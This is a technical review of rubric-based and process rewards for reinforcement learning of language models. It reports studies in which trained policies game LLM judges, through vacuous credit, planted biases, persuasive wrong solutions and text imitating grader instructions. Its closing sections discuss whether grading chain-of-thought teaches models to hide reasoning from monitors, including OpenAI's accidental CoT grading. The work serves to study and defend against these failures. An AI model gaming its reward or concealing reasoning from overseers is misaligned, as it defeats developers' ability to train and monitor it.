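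In the baker problem, the factual criteria would be finding the 48 rolls and the final answer of 29, with a weight of 2 each. The process criterion would be subtracting the rolls sold from the rolls made, with a weight of 1. A response that gave both numbers without explanation would earn 1. A response that found 48, subtracted 19 and got 31 would earn 3/5. Failed attempts therefore get partial credit, so the policy can learn from a group in which no response found the answer.

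The rule is meant to let the policy find sound solutions that differ from the reference. A judge with a list of required steps might mark down an unusual but correct method, but under this rule that verdict wouldn't lower the reward. Some sound solutions may still not qualify, because the factual criteria include intermediate results that an unusual method may never produce. The rule also gives full reward to bad reasoning that happens to produce all the right numbers, the problem Lin and colleagues' gate is meant to address.

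With this reward, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 53.7% over 12 benchmarks, compared with 52.3% for answer rewards and 52.7% for a judge that rated responses against a reference answer. Removing the process criteria lowered the average only to 53.5%. This small drop is weak evidence against process criteria in general, because this reward does not count them when the facts are right.

Using the rubric as feedback produced a larger gain, raising the average to 55.8%. If none of the policy's first seven attempts meets every criterion, the trainer shows the policy its best attempt and the criteria that attempt failed, and the policy writes an improved version as the eighth. Bi and colleagues also leave out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, so small differences between partial scores have only small effects on the update.

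### A separate reward for each step

In all three of these methods, every token in a response still gets the same advantage. Xie and colleagues designed Step-wise Rubrics as Rewards, or SRaR, to correct the misdirected credit that their diagnostic had revealed. It uses their GPT-5 rubrics and works as follows:

1. The policy writes eight solutions to a problem, each divided into numbered steps.
2. For every rubric item, a judge decides whether the solution meets it and which step it concerns.
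3. Each item adds points to that step or subtracts them. The key steps in a rubric share 0.8 points, the bonus items share 1 point, and the pitfalls share a penalty of 1.
4. For each step number, the method compares the rollouts' points. It subtracts their average and divides by their standard deviation, as GRPO does for whole responses. If only one rollout has an item for that step, the result is 0.
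5. Every token in the step gets this number plus the rollout's advantage from the answer check. The answer part also includes a small reward for following the format.

To see the effect in the baker problem, suppose the rubric has two key steps, the multiplication and the subtraction, and the policy writes four solutions in the right format.

| Solution | Advantage from the answer | Total for step 1 | Total for step 2 |
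|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 8 = 48, 48 − 19 = 29 | +1 | +2 | +2 |
| 6 × 8 = 46, 46 − 19 = 29 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 × 8 = 48, 48 − 19 = 31 | −1 | 0 | −2 |
| 6 × 8 = 46, 46 − 19 = 27 | −1 | −2 | 0 |

The second solution, in which two errors cancel, is no longer reinforced. In the third, the correct multiplication is no longer penalized for the faulty subtraction after it. If all four solutions had multiplied correctly, the rubric term for step 1 would have been 0, so a step that every solution gets right receives no extra reinforcement.

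The comparison assumes that steps with the same number serve the same purpose. If one solution restates the problem in step 1 and multiplies in step 2, while the others subtract in step 2, the method compares its multiplication with their subtraction. The judge also has to assign items to steps correctly. On 664 items, it agreed with two of the researchers 89.3% of the time on whether the solution met the item. When the judge and the researchers both named a particular step, they agreed on it 80.7% of the time.

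The point values are also a little odd, because a bonus item for an elegant approach is usually worth more than all the required steps combined.

### What changed when steps got their own credit

Xie and colleagues compared SRaR with Rubrics as Rewards, using the same rubrics and judge for both. The scores are averages over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | 8B model | 32B model |
|---|---|---|
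| None | 53.4% | 54.6% |
| Answer only, GRPO | 58.5% | 61.7% |
| Answer only, DAPO | 67.3% | 72.3% |
| Rubrics as Rewards | 69.0% | 73.1% |
| SRaR | 72.5% | 75.8% |

SRaR beat Rubrics as Rewards by 3.57 points with the smaller model and 2.75 with the larger one. It also beat DAPO by 5.3 and 3.5 points, which is the best measure of its gain over answer rewards because both used the same training recipe. Changing the recipe from GRPO to DAPO, with no judge or rubric, added 8.7 and 10.7 points, so a team with a poor recipe would gain more by improving it first.

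The researchers argue that step-level credit helps most on problems with long solutions. With the 8-billion-parameter model, the gain over Rubrics as Rewards across the six benchmarks had a correlation of 0.91 with the average number of solution steps. The larger model's results fit this pattern poorly. Minerva Math, which had the shortest solutions and showed no gain with the smaller model, improved by 6.6 points, while the gain on AIME 2025, which had the longest solutions, shrank from 5.8 points to 0.8.

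On programming problems, SRaR beat Rubrics as Rewards on all four benchmarks, by 0.2 to 1.5 points. It scored 1.9 points higher than training with ordinary tests as the reward on one benchmark, 0.7 points lower on another and practically the same on the other two. These gains are small for a method that involved writing 12,000 rubrics and running a judge throughout training.

To find out whether the reasoning improved, the researchers had a judge check every step of one solution to each AIME 2025 problem. The share of solutions with a right answer and no wrong steps, which they call the Faithful Reasoning Rate, was 34.5% (10 of 29) for Rubrics as Rewards and 46.7% (14 of 30) for SRaR. All 14 of SRaR's right answers had no wrong steps, compared with 10 of 12 for Rubrics as Rewards. The result is encouraging, but the difference is four problems, and part of it is due to SRaR getting two more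 right answers.

### Self-correction looping

A model may also get stuck revising its work. Xie and colleagues call this looping, and they blame rubric rewards that give credit for visible effort such as checking and correcting. They counted a response as looping if it had more than 20 self-correction phrases, restarted from step 1, or repeated a step heading, or if more than 10% of its paragraphs were duplicates. They applied these criteria to 32 responses to each AIME 2025 problem.

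| Training | Looping responses | Self-correction phrases per response | Accuracy when looping | Accuracy otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.8% | 0.9 | 25.9% | 16.1% |
| Rubrics as Rewards | 48.1% | 25.4 | 24.2% | 53.4% |
| SRaR | 26.5% | 14.8 | 42.5% | 52.8% |

On one geometry problem, the model trained with Rubrics as Rewards revised its work 34 times over nearly 31,000 characters and reached its length limit before answering. The SRaR model solved it in four steps and 6,640 characters. When neither model looped, they were right about equally often, so SRaR's advantage on this benchmark seems to come from looping less and recovering more often when it does. Some of this pattern may reflect problem difficulty, since hard problems probably cause more looping.

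It is less clear that the rubric reward caused the looping. The untrained model looped even more by this definition, mostly by repeating itself, since it hardly ever used a self-correction phrase. Training with Rubrics as Rewards lowered the overall looping rate but made self-correction far more common. Answer-only training also often leads to longer reasoning with more second thoughts, as DeepSeek found with R1-Zero. Attributing the looping to the rubrics would therefore require comparison with a model trained on answers alone, and the published comparison has no figures for one.

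### Which parts of SRaR matter

When each step's score was not normalized by comparing it across rollouts, SRaR averaged 56.8%, far below ordinary answer rewards. Rubric items that every rollout met still added to the advantage, and the policy learned to put its whole solution into step 1 so that every token received credit for all the points. One such response contained more than 4,000 tokens of reasoning under a single heading.

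Keeping the answer and rubric scores separate mattered much less. In another run, the researchers merged the two into one score before calculating the advantage, but still gave the credit only to the steps the rubric covered. This version averaged 72.1%, compared with 72.5% for full SRaR, and did better on AIME 2024 but worse on AIME 2025. DAPO did about equally well with and without numbered steps, so dividing responses into steps did not measurably reduce accuracy.

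The type of rubric item also made little difference. SRaR averaged 71.4% with only the key steps, 72.0% with only the pitfalls and 70.9% with only the bonus items. A typical rubric has one or two pitfalls, so using them alone gave most of the benefit with far less judging. But pitfalls added nothing in Gunjal and colleagues' medical runs, perhaps because their rubric writers had no flawed solutions to work from.

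### Can a policy still gain by gaming the rubric?

SRaR keeps rubric scores out of the average and standard deviation used for the answers, but it still adds the rubric term to the advantage. A rollout that raises its rubric score relative to the others therefore raises its advantage. This contradicts Xie and colleagues' claim that separating the two terms prevents any rollout from inflating its overall advantage by gaming the rubric.

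The rubric term is also large enough to outweigh the answer term. The paper includes a proof that, after normalization, the answer term and the rubric term for each step both have a mean square of 1. Suppose that four of eight rollouts are right, and a wrong one is the only rollout to earn a bonus in step 2, where the other seven have equal scores. That rollout's answer term is −1 and its rubric term for step 2 is √7, or about +2.65. The tokens in that step therefore get about +1.65, and training makes them more likely. The designers may want this if the idea in the step is good, but the same thing would happen if the judge had given the bonus by mistake.

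Separation keeps rubric scores from changing the part of the advantage that comes from the answer. It also limits the rubric term to 2.65 in a group of eight rollouts, however many points a rollout collects. Both effects make training steadier, but they don't remove the incentive to collect points. When every answer in a group is wrong, the rubric term is the only one left, unless the trainer discards such groups, as DAPO does.

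The formula still gives some reward for putting everything into one step. Suppose four rollouts contain the same correct solution and meet the same three key steps, but three of them spread the work over three numbered steps while the fourth puts it all in step 1. In step 1, the fourth rollout has 0.8 points and the others have 0.27 each, so every token of the fourth gets a rubric term of +1.73 and the others' first steps get −0.58. In steps 2 and 3, the other three rollouts have equal scores, so their rubric term is 0. The fourth rollout therefore gets more rubric reward without reasoning any better. The published examples from full SRaR still have several steps, so this incentive may have been too weak to matter over 200 training steps, but it could matter in a longer run.

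The drop in looping therefore needs another explanation. Xie and colleagues also suggest that separate credit lets the policy finish a step and move on, which is plausible. They could test this explanation by measuring looping in the merged version, which keeps step-level credit but removes the separation.

### How much weight to give the reasoning

Palandye and colleagues also trained their half-billion-parameter model on weighted sums of the two rewards, one for matching the reference calculations and one for the answer. The first and last rows of the table show the runs with a single reward.

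| Weight on reasoning | Weight on the answer | Accuracy | Valid traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 53.8% | 40% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 49.3% | Not reported |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 57.4% | Not reported |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 61.1% | 60% |
| 1 | 0 | 63.7% | 22% |

More weight on reasoning generally meant higher accuracy. But giving a tenth of the weight to the answer raised the number of valid traces from 10 to 27 out of 45, while lowering accuracy by only 2.6 points. It also cut the average difference in length from the reference solutions from 6.5 steps to 3.5. Rewarding only matching steps evidently encouraged the model to write too many steps, and even a small reward for the answer reduced this tendency.

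Strangely, training with a weight of 0.1 on the reasoning score worked less well than training with no reasoning reward. Palandye and colleagues suggest that the two signals conflicted, but they ran each setting only once, so ordinary variation between training runs could also explain the result. The success of the reasoning score on its own is easier to explain. The last calculation in the reference solution to a grade-school problem usually produces the answer, so the score already includes something close to an answer check.

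Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity*, varied the weight with a gate in place. They trained a very small model, with 107 million parameters, on artificial stories about people who trade, lend and break objects. Some questions ask who has an object at the end, which requires working forward. Others hide one event and ask the model to infer it, which requires working backward. The remaining questions are about family relationships. With a weight of λ on the reasoning, the reward is

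R = λP + (1 − λ), if the answer is right

R = 0, if the answer is wrong

where P is 1 if a program finds that the whole trace matches the reference and 0 otherwise. At λ = 0.8, their usual setting, a right answer earns 1 with a matching trace and 0.2 without one.

With λ = 0, which rewards only answers, the model was worse at inferring hidden events than before reinforcement learning. A λ of 0.2 was enough to reverse this. Performance on the forward questions peaked at λ = 0.8, and performance on the other questions varied without a clear trend.

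A small weight λ has a large effect partly because GRPO compares rollouts within a group. If every right answer in a group has a matching trace, the rewards are 1 and 0 whatever λ is. If none does, the rewards are 1 − λ and 0, which gives the same advantages for any λ below 1. The weight matters only when some right answers in a group have matching traces and others don't, and then any positive λ ranks the matching traces higher.

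However, Zhu and colleagues counted a test answer as correct only if its trace also matched the reference. Only training with λ above 0 rewards what this test measures. The decline at λ = 0, where the reward depends on answers alone, may therefore mean that the model's traces drifted from the reference format rather than that it gave fewer right answers. Zhu and colleagues also trained only one model per setting and did not try the reward without the gate.

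Lin and colleagues found that a lower weight worked best with their own gated reward. Their 4-billion-parameter model averaged 58.3% with a weight of 0.1 on reasoning, 59.0% with 0.3 and 57.1% with 0.5. The studies' results probably differ because some of the scores track good reasoning more closely than others. Palandye and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues compared the model's steps with a reference solution, and a high score was hard to get without doing the work. Lin and colleagues' score rewarded mentioning the right names, a much looser sign of good reasoning, which would explain why it helped more as a minor part of the reward than as half of it. The right weight for a judge's score should likewise depend on the judge, and a trainer who switches to a weaker judge should probably lower the weight.

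## How models learn to satisfy the judge instead of the task

When a judge supplies the reward, the policy learns to produce more of whatever the judge overrates, so the reward can rise while response quality stalls or falls. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a May 2026 study from Scale AI, distinguishes two forms of this problem. In one, the judge gives credit for criteria that the response doesn't meet. In the other, the response meets the criteria, but they leave out something that matters. A better judge can fix the first problem but not necessarily the second.

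### Credit for criteria the response doesn't meet

To measure the first form, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions with rubrics. The judge was GPT-4o-mini in some runs and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B in others. A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then applied the same rubrics to the same responses. The panel had no influence on training, so if the training judge's scores rise and the panel's don't, the policy is probably exploiting the judge's errors. The panel can be wrong too, but its members agreed with human experts about as well as human graders agree with each other.

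Every 25 steps, the researchers calculated the share of criteria the policy had just started to earn credit for that all three panel members rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. On HealthBench, the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving at the end.

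An ordinary accuracy test would have understated the difference between the judges. On responses from the untrained model, GPT-4o-mini gave false credit two to four times as often as GPT-OSS-120B. During training, it gave about seven times as much.

The judges gave false credit in three ways. In 36% of these errors, the criterion asked for several things and the response supplied only some of them. In 35%, the judge inferred something that the response never stated. In the other 29%, the judge accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic in place of a specific claim. The proportions were nearly the same for both judges, so the stronger judge made fewer errors of the same kinds.

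Running three frontier models throughout training is expensive, so the researchers also propose a warning sign that needs only the policy. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, have it write responses, and then calculate how likely it would be to write those same responses without seeing the rubric. The self-internalization gap is

Δ = average of [log P(response | question) − log P(response | question, rubric)]

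where the log-probabilities are averages per token. Δ is normally negative, and it moves toward zero as the policy learns to write unprompted what it would write with the rubric in front of it. In all four runs, Δ closely followed the panel's scores, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97. With the weak judge, it peaked in the middle of training, within 100 steps of the panel's peak, while the judge's own scores kept rising almost to the end. A trainer could therefore use Δ to decide when to stop. But it measures how well the policy has absorbed the rubric, so it probably can't reveal a fault in the rubric itself.

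### Vacuous credit

In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) look more closely at one of the judge's errors, which they call vacuous credit. The judge gives a high score on a criterion even though the response completely lacks the required information or action. In their example, a patient with a stent asks how often to have checkups and whether this varies by region. The rubric requires the response to ask where the patient lives. The response only says that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge marks the criterion as met.

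To find out how common this is, they took 1,000 responses that had earned credit during training and had GPT-5.5 delete whatever the criterion required, leaving the generic statements in place. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit 82.0% of the time, and GPT-5.4-mini 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 deleted generic statements instead, the figures were 93.1% and 95.0%. For GPT-4o-mini, then, deleting the required content lowered the rate by only 11 points more than deleting generic statements did. Some edits may have left traces of the required content, which would make the judges look worse than they are.

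When a judge gives credit for vacuous responses, training no longer favours responses that meet the criterion. For example, if a vague remark about regions earns as much as asking for the patient's location, GRPO does not favour the question over the remark, and the remark is easier to produce on any topic.

MetaRubric's remedy is to have the judge give each criterion three scores between 0 and 1. Satisfaction is whether the response fulfils the requirement, coverage is whether it contains the required information or action, and support is whether the evidence backs it up. The credit is the lowest of the three:

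credit = min(satisfaction, coverage, support)

In the stent example, a satisfaction score of 1 would add nothing to the reward if the judge gave coverage a 0. The method also caps the total rubric score according to how well the evidence supports the response's claims as a whole. It reduces that score by up to half if the response is irrelevant, incoherent or padded. The policy can therefore lose reward for adding dubious claims that no criterion mentions.

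This remedy still relies on one judge for all three scores, so the errors may coincide. If each check wrongly passed 82% of missing items, all three would pass 55% of them if the errors were independent, but 82% if the errors always coincided. Fan and Yoon therefore add a check that doesn't depend on the judge. A small model reads only the response and answers multiple-choice questions about facts the response should contain. Between stages of training, the method also gives more weight to the kinds of criteria that the policy often fails, and rewrites vague ones. For example, it might change "considers the patient's location" to "asks for the patient's location".

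MetaRubric beat ordinary GRPO with a fixed rubric in all 21 comparisons on medical benchmarks. On PubMedQA, which has definite answers, the gains ranged from 6.0 to 20.4 percentage points. Dr. GRPO achieved much of this gain without the new reward. With a 4-billion-parameter model, GRPO scored 72.4%, Dr. GRPO 76.6% and MetaRubric 78.4%. With an 8-billion-parameter model, Dr. GRPO and MetaRubric were 0.4 points apart. Removing the evidence checks lowered the smaller model's score on the hard part of HealthBench by 1.2 points. Each result comes from a single run, so the evidence that MetaRubric fixes the problem is weaker than the deletion test's evidence that the problem exists.

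### When the rubric leaves something out

The second form of hacking appeared even with the strong judge. In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, the three panel models preferred the trained policy's responses on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric. Without it, they preferred the original model's responses on 78.4%. On seven-point scales, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10, conciseness by 2.91 and overall quality by 1.02.

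The judges without rubrics could be mistaken, and no human experts made the same comparison. But language-model judges tend to favour long answers, which would have helped the trained policy because its answers were much longer.

One cause may be how the rubrics distribute weight. Criteria that reward a response for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that require the judge to verify a claim or penalize unwanted content carried only 8.6%. During training, the share of criteria the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for the first kind and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for the second. A rubric writer can list the facts that belong in an answer but not every way an answer could go wrong. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) points out that even the safety criteria, with 8.4% of the weight, often require only a statement such as advice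 to see a doctor, which a policy can add to any response.

A stronger judge also reduced this problem. Replacing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge during training cut the decline in overall quality from 2.26 to 0.95 points in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found the same reversal in medicine but attributes it to adding up the verdicts. Its experiments suggest that both explanations are partly right, since changing only how the verdicts were combined undid less than half of the damage in medicine and recovered at most 3.2 of the 11.2 points of appropriateness lost in science. Another control suggests that optimizing the rubric score did the harm, because training a model to imitate example responses from the same rubric dataset raised its appropriateness score from 54.1 to 66.3. In repeated runs with the summed reward, appropriateness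 fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 steps.

### Planting a known bias

Real judges have many biases at once, and nobody can observe the true quality of a response directly. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, get around this by planting a bias of their own. They model a judge's score as

score = true quality + bias + noise

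Under GRPO, a judge's errors do harm mainly when they favour some responses in a group over others, because noise tends to average out and a bias shared by the whole group cancels. Suppose four responses have true qualities of 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, and only the worst one contains a feature that the judge wrongly rewards with an extra 0.5. The bias raises that response's advantage from −1.34 to +1.52, the highest in the group.

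The researchers trained Qwen3-4B in an environment called CHERRL, using an ordinary judge's rubric score as the stand-in for true quality. To introduce a bias, a second judge added 0.5 whenever a response had a certain feature. They tested four features (particular words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a specific format) on instruction-following and medical tasks. In six of the eight runs, the policy learned to exploit the bias, and the ordinary score stalled or fell while the total rose. When self-praise was rewarded, the medical model scored 36.1 on HealthBench, compared with 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without an added bias.

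The policy began exploiting some biases much sooner than others. It started exploiting the bias toward blessings in medicine at about step 68, but didn't exploit the bias toward self-praise in either domain until step 460 or later. The researchers attribute the difference to whether each feature was correlated with response quality early in training. In the first 60 steps, the odds of self-praise were about half as high among good responses as among poor ones, so rewarding quality initially discouraged self-praise. For blessings in medicine, the odds were about equal. The pattern held broadly across the runs, but there were only six.

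The policy usually exploited a bias quickly after finding it. The exception was the format, which Qwen3-4B produced only 66% of the time even when instructed to, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

Wang and colleagues also built an agent that searches training logs for hacking without being told which bias they had planted. It compares responses from early and late in a run. Its estimates of when hacking began were off by 20 steps on average. Monitors that looked at one step at a time missed the hacking in three of the six runs. The planted biases are simpler than natural ones, so detection may be harder in practice.

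### The judge's ability and the policy's lead

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) tested whether hacking depends more on the gap in ability between policy and judge or on the judge's own ability. If the gap matters more, a judge should fail once the policy becomes too capable for it. The study trained models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on grade-school mathematics against judges with 0.6 to 8 billion, in 12 combinations. The judge saw the problem and the solution but no reference answer, and its confidence that the answer was right determined the reward.

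The policies became better at persuading the judges but not much better at mathematics. Average accuracy on the test problems did not rise by more than four points in any combination, and it fell sharply in several. A 3-billion-parameter judge accepted 57% of the smaller policy's answers before training and 91% after, while that policy's accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. Most of the wrong solutions that the judges accepted were fluent and ordinary. In one, every step was correct until the last, which added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41.

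Wang measured a judge's ability by the chance that it would score a random correct solution above a random wrong one. Policies learned to get a smaller share of wrong answers past judges that did better on this test, with a correlation of −0.69. The correlation with the gap between judge and policy was weaker, at −0.30. In a comparison Wang had specified in advance, the policy fooled the judge sooner in the pair with the larger gap in the judge's favour. But ability and gap are closely related, and 12 combinations were too few to separate their effects statistically. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and it solved the problems about as well as the policy did, so the experiment provides little evidence about policies that are clearly stronger than their judges.

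A judge's size was a poor predictor of how well it resisted being fooled. Among judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the policy learned to make a Qwen judge accept 37% of the wrong answers it would originally have caught, compared with 67% for a Llama judge and 85% for an OLMo judge.

Wang also repeated the training with an answer check in place of the judge. The larger policy's accuracy rose by 5.4 points, so the judge had caused its earlier lack of progress. The smaller policy gained 2.2 points, which could be due to chance. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) reports a similar contrast. When a 4-billion-parameter model trained on its own judgments without a reference answer, the share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, but the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. In a control run, rewarding exact matches with the known answer raised accuracy by three points and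 left the judge's acceptance rate almost unchanged.

Models can also learn to fool a judge that has a reference answer. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) compared judges with rule-based programs for checking mathematical answers. The programs rejected some correct answers because of how the model had written them. The judges made fewer such mistakes in static tests but were easier to hack in training.

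### Predicting which flaw a policy will exploit

A flaw in the judge affects training only if the policy happens to trigger it. In a November study, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combine the two conditions in a quantity they call exposure:

exposure = responses per step × how often the policy produces the pattern × how often the judge wrongly accepts it

Suppose each training step has 256 responses. The policy produces one pattern in 2% of them, and the judge wrongly accepts it 61% of the time, so it earns about 3.1 false rewards per step. A second pattern appears in only 1% of responses, but the judge accepts it 90% of the time, so it earns about 2.3. Testing only the judge would make the second pattern look worse, even though the first earns more false rewards in training.

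The study covers 14 types of worthless answer that some judges accept even when they have the reference answer. These include meaningless text, bare claims of correctness and text that imitates instructions to the grader. The policy, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, almost never produced these by itself (19 times in 174,760 responses), so the researchers added them to its fine-tuning data at different rates, then trained it with GRPO against seven judges. The policy exploited a flaw in 12 of the main runs, and each time the first flaw it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. The judge's error rate alone predicted the first flaw in six of those runs, and the policy's habits alone in two. Exposure also predicted it in six further runs with only two patterns in the fine-tuning data, and in three of four runs in which a rule blocked one pattern.

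All of the exploitation occurred on hard problems, which the policy had solved only once or twice in eight attempts. GRPO gives more weight to a success when successes are rare in the group, so an accepted exploit's advantage was about 2.6 times as large on hard problems as on easy ones.

The study also shows that a more accurate judge may be easier to hack. A judge fine-tuned to check answers had a balanced accuracy of 97.9% on ordinary responses, compared with 93.3% for the original model. But it accepted several of the worthless patterns far more often, and the policy exploited it in all three runs on hard problems, compared with one of three for the original model. Wang's finding that more capable judges are harder to hack therefore may not hold for specially trained judges.

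The two studies also concern different kinds of hacking. Wang's concerns fluent wrong solutions, which a weak policy writes constantly. In Wang's runs with the smaller policy and the 3-billion-parameter judge, about three quarters of the 64 responses per step were wrong, and the judge initially accepted roughly a quarter of those. That is an exposure of about 13 per step. The lowest exposure for any pattern exploited in the main runs of Lyu and colleagues was 1.9. The higher exposure may be why Wang's judge began to fail within about 20 steps.

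An audit of this kind requires little sampling, since 4,000 responses were enough to measure the policy's habits. However, it covers only patterns the auditor already knows and predicts only the first exploit. In several runs, another pattern that the judge accepted more readily later displaced the first exploit.

### Which rewards are most exposed?

None of these experiments trains the same policy separately on answer checks, problem-specific rubrics and general criteria, then compares the resulting hacking. The closest are the two controls that compared an answer check with a judge asked one general question, whether the answer is right. In both, the answer check was much harder to hack. The rest of the comparison is inferred from how the rewards work.

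| Reward | Likely route to undeserved reward | How widely one trick should work |
|---|---|---|
| Answer check by a program | A right answer from a guess, a shortcut or faulty reasoning | On problems where guessing often succeeds |
| Rubric for each problem | Vague mentions that the judge accepts, or extra material that no criterion penalizes | On many problems, if their criteria are similar |
| General criteria | Fluent errors, or a style that the judge associates with quality | On every problem |

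The last column follows an argument in *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026). A policy that learns to open every answer with a neat bulleted summary will satisfy "well organized" whatever the answer says, so training reinforces the habit on every prompt. No such general habit satisfies a criterion that requires a dose of 150 mEq. In practice the distinction is less sharp, because large sets of problem-specific rubrics also contain many generic criteria.

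Their experiments are consistent with this argument but don't rule out other explanations. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they also had the responses graded by Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge that costs about 20 times as much. Sonnet's scores peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising. Late in training, the responses consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists.

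To make such tricks less reliable, Yang and colleagues drop a random 30% to 50% of each rubric's criteria at every step, using the same selection for all rollouts on a prompt. Dropping about half raised the stronger judge's average score over the last third of training by 2 points in medicine and 7 in science. The best score during training hardly changed in medicine and rose by about 2 points in science, so the method mainly slows the decline, and stopping training at the right time would give most of the benefit without it. Tyagi and colleagues propose putting more weight on the criteria that best separate the rollouts, but in medicine this did slightly worse than leaving the rubric alone. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead tries to repair faulty criteria before training begins.

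General criteria may have an advantage because a model can't meet a requirement that no step contains an error by adding more material, whereas most of the weight in the Scale AI rubrics rewarded additions. This only helps if the judge can find the errors unaided, and Wang's judges often couldn't, even in grade-school arithmetic. Also requiring a correct answer, as PRIME does, would prevent a fluent solution with a wrong answer from receiving any reward.

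## What grading does to reasoning as evidence about the model

Developers read models' reasoning to find out what the models are doing. If a judge grades the hidden reasoning, the policy may learn to write whatever scores well. This may make the policy less accurate, and developers then also learn less from its reasoning. That loss of information is the main safety objection to process rewards, and it depends on both the criteria and which text the judge grades.

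### The objection to grading hidden reasoning

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about a model's behaviour. The monitor is usually another language model, and the properties include deception and whether the model relied on a particular hint. In OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025), GPT-4o with a simple prompt was very effective at catching reward hacking by a much stronger model in programming tasks. It did far better when it could read the stronger model's reasoning than when it saw only actions and outputs.

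*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why hidden reasoning can be informative. On hard tasks, the model needs the reasoning as working memory, because a transformer, the standard design for language models, can do only a limited number of sequential steps without writing something down. On easier tasks, the model doesn't need to write out its reasoning but tends to anyway.

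In ordinary RLVR, hidden reasoning earns reward only by leading to a good answer, so it may contain things the model has learned not to show in its responses, such as an intention to cheat. But if a process reward uses a judge that marks down remarks about cheating, the model can raise its score by no longer cheating or by no longer mentioning it, and the score alone doesn't show which happened.

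Korbak and colleagues think grading reasoning could sometimes be justified. It might make models reason more safely, and it might allow supervision of tasks whose results are hard to evaluate. They say a developer could reasonably accept a small loss of monitorability for a dramatic improvement in alignment.

How much evidence is lost probably depends on the criteria. A judge that checks whether 6 × 8 is 48 gives the policy no obvious incentive to leave anything out. Criteria for tidiness or relevance are riskier because they can penalize remarks that would be useful to a monitor. *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* (2026) found that training a model to reason in a particular style can make its reasoning disclose less, even when the training looks harmless. General criteria concern style more often than problem-specific ones do, so they may carry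 more of this risk, unless they cover only whether the steps are valid.

### Accidental grading at OpenAI

OpenAI describes the chain of thought as a private space where a model can think without penalty, and its policy is to keep that text out of rewards. In May 2026, it disclosed that some of its training had accidentally broken this policy. According to a news post, *OpenAI Just Admitted a Safety Process Went Wrong During Training*, the error affected GPT-5.4 Thinking, the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, and the mini models from GPT-5.3 to GPT-5.4, but not GPT-5.5.

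OpenAI showed a draft of its analysis to Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, which published its assessment as *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. According to OpenAI's figure, reported in the review, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the trajectories, or complete training attempts, for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI found the problem after it built a system to detect grading of the chain of thought (CoT) and ran it on past training.

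OpenAI looked for damage in three ways:

- It compared the scores that graders gave with and without access to the reasoning. They disagreed about as often as two graders without access whose prompts differed slightly.
- It tracked a monitorability score through the affected training, and the score stayed fairly constant. It also retrained GPT-5.4 Instant and saw no effect on the score, but it did not repeat this for GPT-5.4 Thinking.
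- It ran experiments that put pressure on the reasoning deliberately, to see how much training it takes to change it. All but one used more affected samples than any of the released models had, and the properties OpenAI measured did not change substantially.

OpenAI concluded that the error was unlikely to have had a substantial effect on monitorability.

### What the tests could miss

Redwood Research mostly agrees. The reviewer wrote that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the disclosure would otherwise have caused. The tests rule out a large, easily measured effect, but they could have missed a weak or rare one.

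The comparison of graders is not very sensitive. If two graders without access to the reasoning disagree 3% of the time because of their prompts, an extra 1% of disagreement caused by access would be hard to notice. That 1% might still matter in a very large training run. The reviewer guesses that the run could have involved ten trillion tokens. If the grader scored 1.5% of them and access changed its verdict on 1% of those, the number of affected tokens would be

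10,000,000,000,000 × 0.015 × 0.01 = 1.5 billion

This could plausibly be more training than was used in almost any published study of how quickly reinforcement learning damages monitorability. The scale is commercially sensitive, so outsiders can't check it.

The reviewer also assumes that weak pressure on many trajectories has about the same effect as strong pressure on proportionally fewer, and knows of no strong evidence against this. But the assumption could understate the effect of weak pressure under GRPO, which magnifies tiny score differences when all the rollouts in a group would otherwise get the same score.

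The monitorability score could also miss a narrow change. Suppose the model mentions a misaligned goal in 0.1% of the affected trajectories, or 0.0015% of all trajectories, and the grader marks down only those. (The review gives 0.015%, apparently because of an arithmetic error.) The model might stop mentioning the goal while the rest of its reasoning, and therefore its score, stayed the same. OpenAI staff told the reviewer that this was unlikely but could not share their reasons. The reviewer estimates a roughly 3% chance that the training suppressed such statements.

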